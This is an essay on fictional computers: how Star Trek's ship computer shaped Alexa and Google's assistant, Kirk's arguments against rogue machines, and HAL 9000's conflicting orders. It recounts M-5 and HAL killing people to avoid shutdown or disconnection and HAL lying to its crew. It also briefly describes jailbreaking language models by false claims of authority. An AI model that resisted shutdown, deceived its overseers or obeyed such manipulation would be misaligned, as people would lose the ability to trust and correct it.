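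About 95 per cent of the exchanges with the computer were brief and functional, leaving only about 70 others in seven years of television. Characters say "Deck Five" in the lift without adding "please" or "thank you". Stevens's *Comparing Voice User Interfaces*, a note on the researchers' published dataset, reports that the computer often doesn't speak at all.

Axtell also compared the crew's requests with what people ask of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and was surprised by how well they matched. Both groups want entertainment and control of household things, such as the heating or a cup of tea. Alexa could not do the harder analysis, such as scanning an alien life form. Companies were trying to make talking to their assistants as much like human conversation as possible, but Axtell concluded that "maybe that's not what we really want". Munteanu added that the series leads people to expect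 voice assistants to do more than they can.

The count is solid evidence of how television writers imagined a good voice interface, but weaker evidence of what people want from one. An episode lasts 45 minutes, so the writers had good reason to save long conversations for the actors. The fictional computer also rarely mishears anyone, so its dialogue needs few of the "did you mean" exchanges that lengthen conversations with real voice interfaces.

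Two experiments come closer to testing Axtell's suggestion. In *Keep it Short* (Haas, Rietzler and colleagues, 2022), 72 people made eight common requests to a voice assistant, which answered each one in full sentences and in two styles of clipped keywords. People found the short answers about as useful and likable as the full sentences, and more efficient, especially after commands. But no style was a clear favourite overall, and people preferred full sentences for the news.

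*Toward Metaphor-Fluid Conversation Design for Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Chin and colleagues, 2025), however, found some advantages to a less uniform manner. In the experiment, 91 people heard recordings of two assistants, one that was businesslike throughout and one that changed its manner to suit the task and talked more. They found the second more enjoyable and likable and were readier to adopt it, but they did not trust it more or think it more intelligent. The experiment can't separate the effect of the changing manner from that of the extra talk, which some listeners disliked, including a daily Alexa user who said, "I don't look to it for human conversation". Picard's style of ordering tea seems to suit commands, but the case for it is much weaker when people want the news or some company.

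### The engineers who wanted to build it

Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search rankings team, told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that the company's search engine was destined to become the *Star Trek* computer. Many technology companies like to mention *Star Trek*, and a Slate (2013) reporter who had dismissed this as marketing for years went to Google to ask whether Singhal meant it. Singhal said that the computer was more than a metaphor for outsiders: "It is the ideal that we're aiming to build". Two of his colleagues had already mentioned the computer, unprompted, when the reporter asked them about the future of search.

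In *Building the search engine of the future*, a post on Google's blog, Singhal recalls watching every episode as a child in India and imagining a starship computer that could instantly answer anything he asked. He told Slate that the search team brought up the series when discussing improvements. Someone might say that "Captain Kirk never pulled out a keyboard to ask a question", and the team would take that as a reason to work harder on speech recognition. This is better evidence of influence than a speech, because it describes engineers using the fiction to choose what to work on. Google also codenamed its voice assistant Majel, after Majel Barrett, according to Fortune.

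In a 2016 interview replayed in WBUR's *The Prime Effect* (2021), Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, says that the long-term vision for Alexa was that "it would become the Star Trek computer". People would be able to ask it anything, have it do things for them, and talk to it naturally. Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo* reports that he played *Star Trek* with his friends as a boy and sometimes took the part of the computer.

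David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, called the *Star Trek* computer Alexa's "north star" and thought such a computer was still decades away. VentureBeat, which reported his remarks, adds that Amazon encouraged the Alexa team to add functions from the fictional computer and that it let customers wake the device by saying "computer".

Senior people at both companies repeatedly and publicly named this computer as their goal, but Alexa might have turned out the same without it. Brad Stone, a journalist who has written two books about Amazon, told WBUR that Bezos was also looking for a way to exploit the company's lead in cloud computing. The engineers and marketers wanted a practical music player, and they and Bezos compromised. The first prototypes understood so little that Bezos told the one in his home to shoot itself in the head, which the engineers heard when they reviewed the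 recordings.

The engineers also remembered a more talkative machine than the one on television. Tamar Yehoshua, a director on Google's search team, said that the *Star Trek* computer "can have a conversation with you", and Bezos wanted Alexa to be easy to converse with. But very few of the exchanges Axtell counted were conversations. Desai and colleagues similarly criticize Amazon's choice of the word "assistant", because the Enterprise's computer was a servant built to carry out commands, not to provide company.

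Singhal's memory was more accurate in one respect: he told Time, in *Where Google Search Is Going*, that the computer "fades into the background". Amazon later made this a goal under the name "ambient intelligence". It estimated that Alexa started more than 30 per cent of its smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything, whereas the Enterprise's computer mostly waits for somebody to speak.

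### The assistants that arrived

Amazon's current assistant, Alexa+, talks far more than the Enterprise's computer did. Amazon (2025) advertises that it "can converse about virtually anything". It uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, so what it says may be false. A language model learns to predict text, and a false sentence can be as easy to predict as a true one, so its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones. The Enterprise's computer usually reports when it lacks the data. Spock's chess test would be less useful for testing a language model, because a model that plays well, or answers a hundred test questions correctly, can still make up its answer to the next question.

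Singhal admired the fictional computer because it gave "one right answer". His colleague Scott Huffman already saw a difficulty with that in 2013. He gave Time the example of whether Natalie Portman did her own dancing in the film *Black Swan*, which she and her body double disagreed about. This problem doesn't arise on the Enterprise, because the scriptwriters decide what is true there.

Today's assistants also act as agents, carrying out tasks as well as answering questions. Alexa+ can order food and make reservations. *The AI Voice Assistant Arms Race Is Far From Over* (Pero, 2026) describes a reported Amazon project to have Alexa+ handle several steps at once, such as booking a ride and texting a friend. An assistant that takes more steps on its own has to guess more about what the person meant.

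In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the Enterprise's computer badly misinterprets a request. Data, the ship's android officer, is playing Sherlock Holmes on the holodeck and solves every mystery immediately because he has read them all. The engineer, Geordi La Forge, tells the computer to create an opponent who can defeat Data, when he means one who can defeat Holmes. The computer, which has no will of its own, follows the instruction literally and produces a Professor Moriarty who is aware that he is in a simulation and soon gains control of the ship.

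## Star Trek's ruling and rogue computers, and how Kirk defeats them

The Enterprise's computer takes orders, but other computers in the original *Star Trek* rule planets or kill people. Captain Kirk stops all of them, and in four of the six cases below he does it by talking.

| Machine and episode | Original instruction | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landru, "The Return of the Archons" (1967) | Secure the good of the people | It keeps the peace by controlling their minds | Kirk persuades it that it is evil, and it destroys itself |
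| War computers, "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967) | Simulate a war and list the dead | The computers work, and the people on the list go to their deaths | Kirk blows them up |
| Nomad, "The Changeling" (1967) | Look for new life | After an accident it kills any life it finds imperfect | Kirk shows that it is imperfect, and it destroys itself |
| Vaal, "The Apple" (1967) | Unknown | It keeps its people ignorant and childless, and attacks visitors | The Enterprise fires on it |
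| Norman, "I, Mudd" (1967) | Serve people | He and his fellow androids plan to take charge of humanity | A paradox stalls him |
| M-5, "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | Run a starship so that people need not risk their lives | It treats a war game as a real attack | Kirk persuades it that it is a murderer, and it shuts down |

### Landru

About six thousand years before Kirk arrives on the planet Beta III, a leader named Landru ended a war that was destroying it by returning people to a simpler way of life. He programmed a computer with everything he knew, and it has ruled in his name ever since. Kirk comes looking for the Archon, a starship that vanished there a century earlier, and finds people wandering the streets with fixed smiles. They call themselves the Body. Hooded Lawgivers "absorb" anyone who disobeys, making them as contented as everyone else.

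At six in the evening, Landru's smiling subjects begin the Festival, twelve hours in which they smash windows and attack one another. At six in the morning they go back to smiling. A young woman comes home in great distress, apparently after a sexual assault, and her father tells the visitors that it was Landru's will. Reactor's *The Return of the Archons*, a review of the episode, explains the Festival as an outlet for urges that people must otherwise suppress. If so, Landru has not created the world "without hate, without fear, without conflict" that it boasts of.

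The Lawgivers have no idea what to do when Kirk simply refuses to come with them. They freeze until new orders arrive, and from this Spock and Kirk work out that the orders come from a machine. They shoot a hole in the wall behind Landru's projected image and find the computer. *There'll Be No Archons Here*, a detailed synopsis, gives the order of the debate that follows. Set out as premises and a conclusion, Kirk's case is:

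1. Landru's prime directive is the good of the Body.
2. Without freedom of choice there is no creativity.
3. Without creativity the Body dies.
4. Landru allows no freedom of choice.
5. So Landru is killing the Body, and its own directive requires it to destroy itself.

Landru replies that it reserves creativity for itself. When Kirk asks what it has done for the potential of each individual, it answers, "Insufficient data." It then breaks down, calling on the original Landru for help.

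Kirk's argument holds Landru to its own standard but does not expose a logical contradiction. It depends on the second and third premises, yet he offers no evidence for either, and the Body has survived for six thousand years. Even if Landru accepted both premises, the sensible conclusion would be to allow people more freedom, which it could do without destroying itself.

The ship's sociologist stays behind to help. He soon reports half a dozen domestic quarrels in one morning and calls the result "certainly human".

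### The two Kirk doesn't argue with

The planets Eminiar VII and Vendikar have been at war for five hundred years without dropping a bomb. Their linked computers simulate each attack and work out who would have died, and those people walk into disintegration chambers. A treaty obliges both sides to meet their quotas of deaths. Eminiar's ruler passionately defends the arrangement because, although it kills people, it spares cities and culture.

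Kirk argues with the ruler, not the computers. He says they have made war so neat and painless that they have no reason to end it. Then he blows up Eminiar's computers, which breaks the link and voids the treaty, so both planets must choose between real bombs and peace talks. The essay *Star Trek (1966-69)* observes that the people of Eminiar have become extensions of the simulation and suffer physical consequences that the computers don't. The computers aren't tyrants, though, because they decide only who is on the list, and people wrote the treaty that makes the list binding.

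Vaal rules a village on a planet that looks like paradise, but lightning and exploding rocks there kill members of Kirk's landing party. The villagers bring Vaal food, and it looks after them. They can't farm, they have no science, and they have no children because Vaal forbids sex. The episode never explains who built it or why. Spock calls the arrangement "a splendid example of reciprocity" and accuses McCoy of judging another culture by human standards. McCoy answers that there are absolutes, including the right to conditions that permit growth. Kirk agrees with McCoy, stops the villagers from feeding Vaal, and has the Enterprise fire on it until it goes dead.

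### Nomad

Nomad, a floating probe about a metre long, has killed all four billion inhabitants of the Malurian system before it meets the Enterprise. Its inventor, Jackson Roykirk, had sent it from Earth in the early 2000s to look for new life. A meteor damaged its memory, and it drifted until it met Tan Ru, an alien probe that collected soil samples and sterilised them. The two machines repaired each other and merged. Their instructions, each harmless on its own, combined into one that nobody had written, and Nomad now looks for life and sterilises whatever it considers imperfect.

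It spares the Enterprise only because it mistakes Kirk for Roykirk, whom it calls the Creator. On board, it erases Lieutenant Uhura's memory while trying to find out why people sing. It kills the chief engineer, Scott, and then brings him back to life using the ship's files on human anatomy. It improves the engines until they nearly tear the ship apart. When it kills two guards and explains that "biological units" are inefficient, Kirk loses his temper and tells it that he is a biological unit himself. Nomad reads his medical records, finds him as flawed as everyone else, and prepares to return to Earth and sterilise it. Kirk then argues:

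1. Nomad must sterilise everything that is in error, without exception.
2. Nomad took Kirk for its creator. Its creator was Roykirk, who is dead, so Nomad made an error.
3. Nomad did not discover the mistake and did not correct it by sterilisation, which makes three errors.
4. So Nomad must sterilise itself.

Nomad destroys itself by following its own rule, not because of a contradiction. It has just declared itself perfect, which contradicts the second premise, but once it gives up that belief, the conclusion follows from the rule without contradiction. The crew beam it into space just before it explodes.

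*Episode Review of Star Trek*, by a University of Maryland astronomer, rates Kirk's argument against Nomad as one of his best because it is irrefutable if Kirk cannot lie, whereas his case against Landru rested on a subjective idea of the good. Other reviewers doubt that Nomad should have listened. DeCandido (2015), in *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch*, asks why it would believe a man whose orders it had stopped taking. Torie Atkinson, in Reactor's *The Changeling*, wonders why it doesn't conclude that Kirk, being imperfect, must be the one in error. That conclusion would only have delayed Nomad's defeat a little, because the ship's records name Roykirk as Nomad's builder and Nomad had already shown that it could read them.

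In the first draft of the script, Kirk fed the probe all the literature in the Enterprise's computer, and the amount of illogic in it destroyed the probe.

### Norman and the liar

In "I, Mudd", the crew try to defeat a group of androids with nonsense. One of the androids, Norman, joins the Enterprise as a lieutenant, hijacks the ship and takes it to the androids' planet. Their makers have died out, and the androids now serve Harry Mudd, a swindler, and will not let him leave. They plan to serve the whole human race next, because Norman thinks it too "greedy and corruptible" to roam the galaxy freely. Williamson's humanoids had much the same plan, and their service left people unable to do anything for themselves.

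Scott pretends to die of too much happiness. The others play a game with an invisible explosive, and Spock tells one android that he loves her and tells her identical twin that he hates her. Several androids shut down. Norman, who coordinates the rest, is still working, so Kirk tells him that everything Mudd says is a lie. Mudd then says he is lying. In the version on TrekCore's *Episode Quotes*, Norman reasons that Mudd both must be and cannot be telling the truth, and begs for an explanation because "only humans can explain".

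Mudd's statement to Norman, "I am lying," is the liar paradox. If it is true, then Mudd is lying, so it is false. If it is false, then he isn't lying, so it is true. The paradox doesn't depend on Kirk's remark about Mudd's other statements.

People often confuse this with an older puzzle, in which a Cretan says that all Cretans are liars. *Captain Kirk and the Cretan paradox* (2025) points out that the Cretan's remark is hardly a paradox. It can't be true, since a Cretan said it, but it is false if any other Cretan has ever told the truth. Theme Ontology's *liar paradox theme*, a catalogue entry, treats "I am lying" and "everything I say is false" as equivalent examples, but the second is simply false if Mudd has ever said anything true.

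Norman is the only one of the four who faces a true paradox. Nomad could resolve its contradiction by dropping a belief, but changing what Norman believes about Mudd wouldn't help. Norman has to change his ideas about truth itself. He might decide that some grammatical sentences are neither true nor false, or adopt the logician Alfred Tarski's rule that a language may not describe the truth of its own sentences.

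### M-5

Richard Daystrom designed the Enterprise's ordinary computers as a young man. His new computer, M-5, is meant to replace the captain and most of the crew. Its predecessors, M-1 to M-4, failed. Starfleet, which runs the ship, removes all but twenty of the crew and sends the ship to a war game with M-5 in control.

M-5 does well at first. For a landing party, it chooses a junior geologist because of his experience before he joined Starfleet, and leaves out Kirk and McCoy as non-essential. When two ships stage a surprise drill, it outmanoeuvres both. Commodore Wesley, who commands one of them, sends his compliments to M-5 and calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", using a word that Spock explains means a part that serves no purpose.

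M-5 then destroys a passing freighter that has no crew. It surrounds itself with a force field when Kirk tries to switch it off, and kills an engineer while connecting itself to a stronger power supply. Spock and Scott spend time cutting its steering circuits before finding that M-5 had stopped using them and kept them looking active as a decoy. When four starships arrive for the war game with their weapons turned down, M-5 attacks at full power and kills everyone aboard the Excalibur.

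Daystrom had copied his own "memory engrams", the patterns of his mind, into M-5 so that it would think like a person. He has spent his life trying to show that his early success was no fluke, and he believes that colleagues laughed at him behind his back. M-5 inherited his instability along with his intelligence, and it mistakes ships in a war game for enemies. It was built for a reasonable purpose, to do dangerous work so that people need not die in space. It concludes, as Asimov's Machines did, that it must survive for people's sake, and it kills hundreds of people to protect itself.

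In comments added in 2025 to his *Episode Review of Star Trek* (2008), the Maryland astronomer compares M-5 with generative AI, which absorbs errors and biases from the text it learns from and makes things up, much as M-5 imagined enemies. The comparison is fair but limited, because M-5's flaw came from one man, whom McCoy could diagnose by reading his personnel file, and nobody can do that for the millions of people whose writing goes into a language model.

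Daystrom tries to reason with M-5 and breaks down in the middle of it. Kirk takes over:

1. M-5 holds that murder is contrary to the laws of man and God.
2. M-5 has killed the crew of the Excalibur.
3. That was murder.
4. The penalty for murder is death.
5. So M-5 must die.

When M-5 begins by saying, "This unit cannot murder", it means that it *must* not, because the reason it gives is that murder is against the law. This doesn't contradict the third step, since anyone can break a rule they believe in. Kirk is appealing to M-5's conscience, which it has only because Daystrom copied his own mind into it. That copied mind caused the killing, but it also gives Kirk a way to stop it.

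The third step is the weak one. M-5 thought it was under attack, and killing in mistaken self-defence usually isn't murder. M-5 accepts its guilt anyway and shuts down, leaving the Enterprise without shields in front of ships that have permission to destroy it. Kirk leaves the shields down on purpose, and Wesley holds his fire. Spock says afterwards that pretending to be helpless is the trap M-5 should logically have set. Kirk says he gambled on Wesley's humanity.

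### Could a paradox stop a computer?

In the blog post *Star Trek Computing* (2015), a computer scientist who had just rewatched all 79 episodes complains that too many end with Kirk talking a machine into destroying itself, and adds, "I'd like to see him try that with Siri."

A contradiction really is a disaster in classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, because anything at all follows from it. Suppose Nomad believes both that it is perfect and that it isn't:

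1. Nomad is perfect.
2. So either Nomad is perfect or the Moon is made of cheese. (A true sentence stays true if you add "or" and any other claim.)
3. Nomad is not perfect.
4. So the Moon is made of cheese.

The same steps would prove both that Nomad must sterilise the Earth and that it must not. A machine that acted on every conclusion it could draw would have a reason to do anything, which is alarming but would not by itself make the machine stop.

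Ordinary programs don't draw every conclusion from their data. If a phone's address book has two birthdays for the same person, the phone shows one or both and keeps working. Automated theorem provers come closest to Nomad's reasoning, and many of them look for contradictions on purpose. To prove a claim, the program assumes the claim is false and works out the consequences until two of them contradict each other, then reports that the claim is proved.

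A badly written program could still get stuck on Mudd's sentence. If it had to keep revising its answer until the answer stopped changing, it would switch between true and false forever, because each answer implies the other. A limit of a thousand rounds would prevent this, and on an ordinary computer the user can close the frozen program while the others keep running.

Engineers sometimes want a contradiction to stop a machine. Railway engineers, for example, decide beforehand that a signal should turn red and stop the trains if two sensors disagree about whether the track is clear. Nomad is the most believable of the computers Kirk defeats because it likewise already has a rule for destroying faulty things. Kirk only has to show that the rule applies to Nomad.

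The liar paradox is even less of a problem for a language model, which repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word. A paradox takes no more computing than other text of the same length, and the model can continue without determining whether "I am lying" is true. Its training text contains many explanations of the paradox, so it will probably produce another one. A model that reasons at length before answering may repeat the same reasoning for a while, but its developers can cap how long it runs.

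Kirk's other methods would work better on language models. People have got these models to break their makers' rules by falsely claiming authority or by arguing that the rules allow an exception. Nomad obeys Kirk for most of "The Changeling" because it mistakes him for its maker, and M-5 accepts his account of the law without checking it. One reader commenting on Reactor's review of the Landru episode compared Kirk to a computer virus, because all these machines accept unfiltered data from almost anyone.

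### Freedom, the Fall and losing your job

The most common political reading is that Kirk is defending human freedom. Paul Cantor, a literature professor, told Lopez (2007) that the series was "of course" about the Cold War, with Kirk's Federation representing the United States and its allies. *The Politics of Star Trek*, in the Claremont Review of Books, extends this reading to the computers, treating Landru and Vaal as totalitarian rulers. It compares Kirk to Abraham Lincoln, who held that slavery was wrong whatever local opinion said, and Spock to Lincoln's opponent Stephen Douglas, who was willing to let each state decide. Kirk's speech to Vaal's villagers fits this reading well, since he promises that they will learn to think and work for themselves and that whatever they create will be theirs.

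One problem is that nobody asked the villagers whether they wanted their computer destroyed. Starfleet's Prime Directive forbids captains to interfere with other cultures. It first appears in "The Return of the Archons", where Kirk almost immediately sets it aside, saying that it protects only a "living, growing culture". That exception would cover any society a captain thinks has stopped growing. In Reason's *James Tiberius Kirk, Neocon*, Cantor himself says that the crew travel the galaxy "destroying one functioning civilization after another". Puddephatt's *Adam, Spock, and Eve*, a student essay on "The Apple", argues that it is the crew who deny Vaal's people their freedom of choice.

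The objection is much stronger for Vaal than for Landru. Beta III had an underground resistance whose members risked their lives to help Kirk, and Landru was about to burn up the Enterprise. Vaal's villagers had no complaints until the ship arrived.

In *Malfunction and Transcendence*, Mckee (2023) gives the broken machines a religious reading. Nomad and M-5 fall from programmed order as Adam and Eve fell by disobeying God. On this reading, M-5 should rank below Daystrom, who ranks below God, but it comes to put its own survival above everyone. M-5 even speaks of "the laws of man and God", which makes the parallel clear. The reading fits Nomad, which had an innocent mission and lost it in an accident. It fits M-5 less well, because Daystrom's troubles were in the machine from the start and it had no innocence to lose. It doesn't fit Landru, which never malfunctioned.

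"The Ultimate Computer" is also about people losing their jobs to machines. *Star Trek Re-Watch* (Myers and Atkinson, 2010) reports that the original story, by the mathematician Laurence Wolfe, was mostly about Daystrom and his machine. D. C. Fontana rewrote it extensively and added Kirk's fear of replacement, as a comment on the jobs that mechanisation was destroying in the late 1960s. Kirk asks McCoy whether his own distrust of M-5 comes only from fear of losing his command. McCoy replies that everyone feels sorry for another man who loses his job to a machine, but "when it comes to your job, that's different".

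M-5 then goes mad, so the writers never have to answer Kirk's question. *Star Trek Computing* asks the obvious one: "But what if the computer just did its job?" The only reply in the episode is Spock's reassurance to Kirk that a starship also runs on loyalty to one man, although M-5 had just won a battle drill without anyone's loyalty.

Even so, the series is not hostile to computers. PopMatters' *Star Trek and the Liberal Utopian Dream* interprets "The Ultimate Computer" as a warning against letting computers make decisions for people. Spock, who admires M-5, says that computers make "excellent and efficient servants" but that he has no wish to serve under one. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, Kirk happily uses technology for his own ends but objects when machines' priorities come before human ones.

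That explains five of the six cases, but not Eminiar. Its computers served the priorities of its leaders, who had decided that saving their cities was worth the deaths, and Kirk destroyed the computers anyway. He seems to want people to make such decisions themselves and to feel the consequences.

### Landru's descendants

*Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979) reuses Nomad's story on a larger scale. Aliens rebuild a lost Earth probe, Voyager 6, which returns as V'Ger and destroys whatever it meets. Its mission was to learn everything that can be learned and report to its creator, so it stores a copy of everything it destroys. DeCandido calls "The Changeling" the film's unintended first draft. The film's ending is kinder, though. One of Kirk's officers merges with V'Ger, instead of Kirk arguing it to death, and the two leave for a higher form of existence. Mckee takes this as a sign that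 malfunction in *Star Trek* can also lead to a higher state.

In "Latent Image" (1999), an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, a computer breaks down over a choice it has already made. The ship's doctor, a hologram, has two dying patients with equal chances of survival and time to treat only one. He saves his friend, the other patient dies, and he can't stop going over the decision. In *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android*, Grech, Scerri and Zammit discuss the captain's explanation that his ethical and cognitive programs have formed a feedback loop. She erases his memory of the event, but the loop starts again when he finds out. Kirk would have treated the breakdown as a victory, but this captain begins to wonder whether she had any right to erase the memory.

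The animated comedy *Star Trek: Lower Decks* makes fun of this tradition. One of its villains, Badgey, is a cheerful holographic assistant shaped like a Starfleet badge who tries to murder his users. In "No Small Parts" (2020), another starship visits Beta III and finds the people obeying Landru again, and the captain has to threaten the computer with a paradox.

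## HAL 9000: a computer given orders it cannot reconcile

*2001: A Space Odyssey* opened on 2 April 1968, less than a month after M-5 attacked four starships on *Star Trek*. The film's computer, HAL 9000, also runs a ship and kills people. The last surviving astronaut has to climb into HAL's memory and take it apart, whereas M-5 could be argued into shutting down. Stanley Kubrick directed the film and wrote it with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out that summer.

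People usually attribute HAL's behavior to conflicting orders from his makers, who told him to be truthful and also to keep a secret. Clarke's novel supports most of this explanation, but Kubrick's film barely hints at it, and Kubrick gave a different explanation in an interview.

### What HAL does in the film

HAL runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL speaks in a soft voice. Kubrick told Gelmis, in the interview book *The Film Director as Superstar*, that he picked the actor Douglas Rain for his "bland mid-Atlantic accent".

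Early on, a BBC interviewer asks HAL whether his enormous responsibility ever makes him less confident. HAL replies that no 9000 computer has ever "made a mistake or distorted information". The study guide Shmoop's *2001* quotes the rest of his answer, that by any practical definition they are all "foolproof and incapable of error". The interviewer thinks he heard pride in this. Bowman says that HAL acts as if he has emotions because his makers wanted him to be easy to talk to, but that nobody can truthfully say whether he feels anything.

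Poole plays chess with HAL and resigns when HAL lists the moves that lead to checkmate. HAL gets one move wrong, and Poole doesn't notice. The mistake may be a slip by the filmmakers, but Kubrick had hustled chess games in New York as a young man, so it may be deliberate.

HAL then asks Bowman whether he has any doubts about the mission. HAL mentions rumours of something dug up on the Moon, and finds it odd that three of the crew trained separately and came aboard already in hibernation. Bowman guesses that HAL is preparing a psychological report on the crew. HAL confirms this, and a moment later announces that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will fail within 72 hours.

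Bowman goes outside and brings the unit in, but tests show nothing wrong with it. Mission Control reports that its own 9000 computer indicates HAL has made a mistake. HAL blames "human error" and suggests putting the unit back to see whether it fails. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, a one-man craft, where HAL can't hear them. They agree to disconnect him if he turns out to be wrong, but HAL reads their lips through the window.

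When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL takes control of his pod and uses it to cut off his air. Bowman takes another pod to recover the body and forgets his helmet. While he is gone, HAL turns off the life support of the three sleepers, and a screen displays "Life functions terminated". *What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) quotes the critic Michel Chion, who observed that the ship's builders must have written this message in advance.

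HAL refuses to let Bowman back in. He says he knows about the plan to disconnect him, and that the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman blasts his way in through an emergency airlock, without a helmet, and starts pulling out HAL's memory modules one at a time. HAL admits to "some very poor decisions", promises to do better, says he is afraid, and then sings "Daisy Bell", more and more slowly, until he stops. A recording then plays in which Heywood Floyd, the official behind the mission, reveals that an alien object buried on the Moon sent a radio signal towards Jupiter, and that only HAL has known this during the voyage.

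### The explanations Kubrick cut

Floyd's recording is the best evidence in the film that HAL had a problem with his orders. It shows that he was keeping a secret, but we never hear anyone tell him to lie, and he never complains about the secrecy. We also never learn whether his prediction that the AE-35 unit would fail was a mistake, a lie or the first step of a plan. The film commentary site Idyllopus Press observes that the audience largely forgets this prediction as the story moves on.

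Kubrick and Clarke had written an explanation into their screenplay from the end of 1965, which The Script Savant's *2001 A Space Odyssey* (1965) reproduces. In it, Poole asks HAL if a rumour is true that the sleepers know something about the mission that he and Bowman don't. HAL says he can't answer without knowing everything that all of them know, so Poole tries a series of true-or-false statements. HAL confirms that they are going to Saturn, the destination in this version, and that the trip will take 257 days. The last statement is that the mission has no purpose beyond continuing the space program and learning about the planets. HAL replies, "That's true," and the two men feel rather sheepish.

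After the killings, Simonson, an expert at Mission Control, plays this conversation back to Bowman and tells him that HAL was lying. HAL had the usual "reinforced truth programming", but his makers had also programmed him to lie about this one subject. Simonson thinks the conflict gave HAL something like a neurosis, and that the threat of disconnection was the last straw. HAL had never been unconscious, so he must have thought disconnection was like dying. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," Simonson says, though he calls his theory very speculative.

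Another draft has a second HAL, who speaks while Bowman is disconnecting the first. The Register's *2001* (2018) quotes the second HAL telling Bowman to go ahead because the first has become "dangerously unreliable". According to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, the second computer was meant to explain the first one's behaviour.

Kubrick dropped both explanations. According to Abrams, who worked in Kubrick's archive, Kubrick made the biggest cuts between November 1967 and the summer of 1968, removing the narration and most of the explanatory scenes. Kubrick told Gelmis that some ambiguity was valuable because it let viewers fill in the experience for themselves.

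### Clarke's novel and its sequel

Clarke finished his novel two years before the film's release, according to SF Encyclopedia's *2001*, but Kubrick held it back. Viewers puzzled by the film in April had to wait until the summer for the novel's explanation.

In the novel, keeping the secret makes HAL ill. Deliberate error is "unthinkable" to him, and even hiding the truth gives him a feeling that people would call guilt. He also knows that Bowman and Poole will soon find out he has helped to deceive them. The "conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" slowly wears him down, and he begins to make mistakes without realising it. Earth monitors his performance through the antenna, so this link has come to feel like a conscience he can't fully obey. He reports faults in the antenna because he is trying to break the link, though he would never admit this to himself.

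According to LitCharts' summary of *2001*, HAL might have coped with the guilt if nobody had threatened to disconnect him. In this version, the proposal to disconnect him comes from Earth, and HAL cuts off the message with another antenna failure. He decides to defend himself, "without rancor" but "without pity", and then to follow his emergency orders and continue the mission alone. He kills Poole. When Bowman starts to wake the sleepers, HAL opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship.

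Clarke returned to HAL in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), which Peter Hyams filmed in 1984. HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, travels on a Soviet ship to the abandoned Discovery and switches HAL back on. Chandra had designed HAL to process information "without distortion or concealment", but discovers that HAL had orders to keep the alien object secret. He calls the result a Hofstadter–Moebius loop, a term Clarke made up, and says it made HAL paranoid. HAL worked out that he could meet both requirements if the crew were dead.

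Chandra is angrier in the film of *2010*. *2001*, a page from a University of Southern California project on computers in film, quotes him as saying "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie." The novel of *2010* traces the order to Floyd, but the film clears him and blames the White House. In both versions, Chandra's diagnosis leaves out HAL's fear of disconnection, which set off the killings in Clarke's novel of *2001*.

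Chandra built HAL, and his explanation puts all the blame on other people, but he does get a chance to test it. To escape from Jupiter in time, the crew need HAL to fire Discovery's engines and then stay behind, where he will probably be destroyed. In the film they hide this from him, and he keeps objecting that they should stay and study what is happening to the planet. Chandra then tells him the truth, and HAL goes ahead with the launch.

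Mind Matters' *2010* takes this to mean that HAL obeys orders once he has all the facts, and points out that everyone would have died if Chandra had been wrong. This was only one trial, on a computer Chandra had just repaired, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that HAL will do anything to stay switched on.

### HAL's orders as a logic problem

Suppose HAL has two rules:

- **Truth:** tell the crew the truth about the mission, and conceal nothing from them.
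- **Secrecy:** don't let the crew find out what the mission is for.

HAL has orders not to lie to the crew and not to tell them the mission's secret purpose. If Poole asks what the mission is for, HAL has to break one of these orders. If there is no crew, HAL can't break either, because there is nobody to lie to or tell the secret to. Logicians say that such rules are vacuously satisfied.

Whether HAL can obey both rules depends on the exact wording of the truth rule. If it prohibited only false statements, HAL could obey both by saying "I can't discuss that", although Poole would realise there was a secret. HAL's first answer in the 1965 screenplay is an evasion of this sort, and he has to lie only when Poole asks him whether a statement is true or false. The rules are impossible to reconcile only if the truth rule also forbids concealment, as it does in Chandra's design.

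Now add a third rule, **Life**, which forbids HAL to kill anyone. His options when Poole asks look like this:

| HAL's choice | Truth | Secrecy | Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the crew the purpose | Obeys | Breaks | Obeys |
| Lie or refuse to answer | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |
| Kill the crew | Obeys, trivially | Obeys, trivially | Breaks |

Killing the crew is the only choice that satisfies the first two rules. No choice satisfies all three, so HAL needs the rules ranked by importance. HAL could then discard every choice that breaks the highest rule, do the same with the next rule, and stop when one choice is left.

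If HAL's rules rank truth first, then life, then secrecy, he can neither lie nor kill, so he tells Poole everything. If they rank secrecy first, then life, then truth, he lies or refuses to answer. If life comes first, he tells the truth or keeps the secret, depending on which of the other two rules ranks higher. He kills the crew only if life comes last, so the rule against killing only has to outrank one of the other two to prevent the murders.

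Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human, would have been more than enough to stop HAL from killing the crew, and Stanley Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke knew about it. In their earliest draft, the computer is a robot called Socrates. As a demonstration, his designer tells him to turn off the oxygen to some men in hibernation, and he refuses, citing the First Law.

Ranking life above truth protects the crew only if HAL treats the ranking as strict, so that no number of days of concealment could justify killing them. The robot in "Runaround" got stuck because he weighed his rules against one another, and weighing would be much more dangerous here. Suppose HAL assigns a penalty of 400 points to killing the crew and 2 points to each day of concealment. Keeping the secret over a voyage of 257 days would add up to 514 points, so killing the crew at the start would give a lower total.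 The HAL of Clarke's first novel seems closer to the weighing kind, since the secret wears him down over months.

### Does the conflict explain the killings?

HAL's conflicting orders give him a reason to kill Bowman and Poole, but not the sleepers. In the 1965 screenplay the sleepers already know the secret, so HAL doesn't have to lie to them, and their commander is supposed to explain it to Bowman and Poole when he wakes up. The conflict would also have ended by itself on arrival, when everyone was going to learn the truth.

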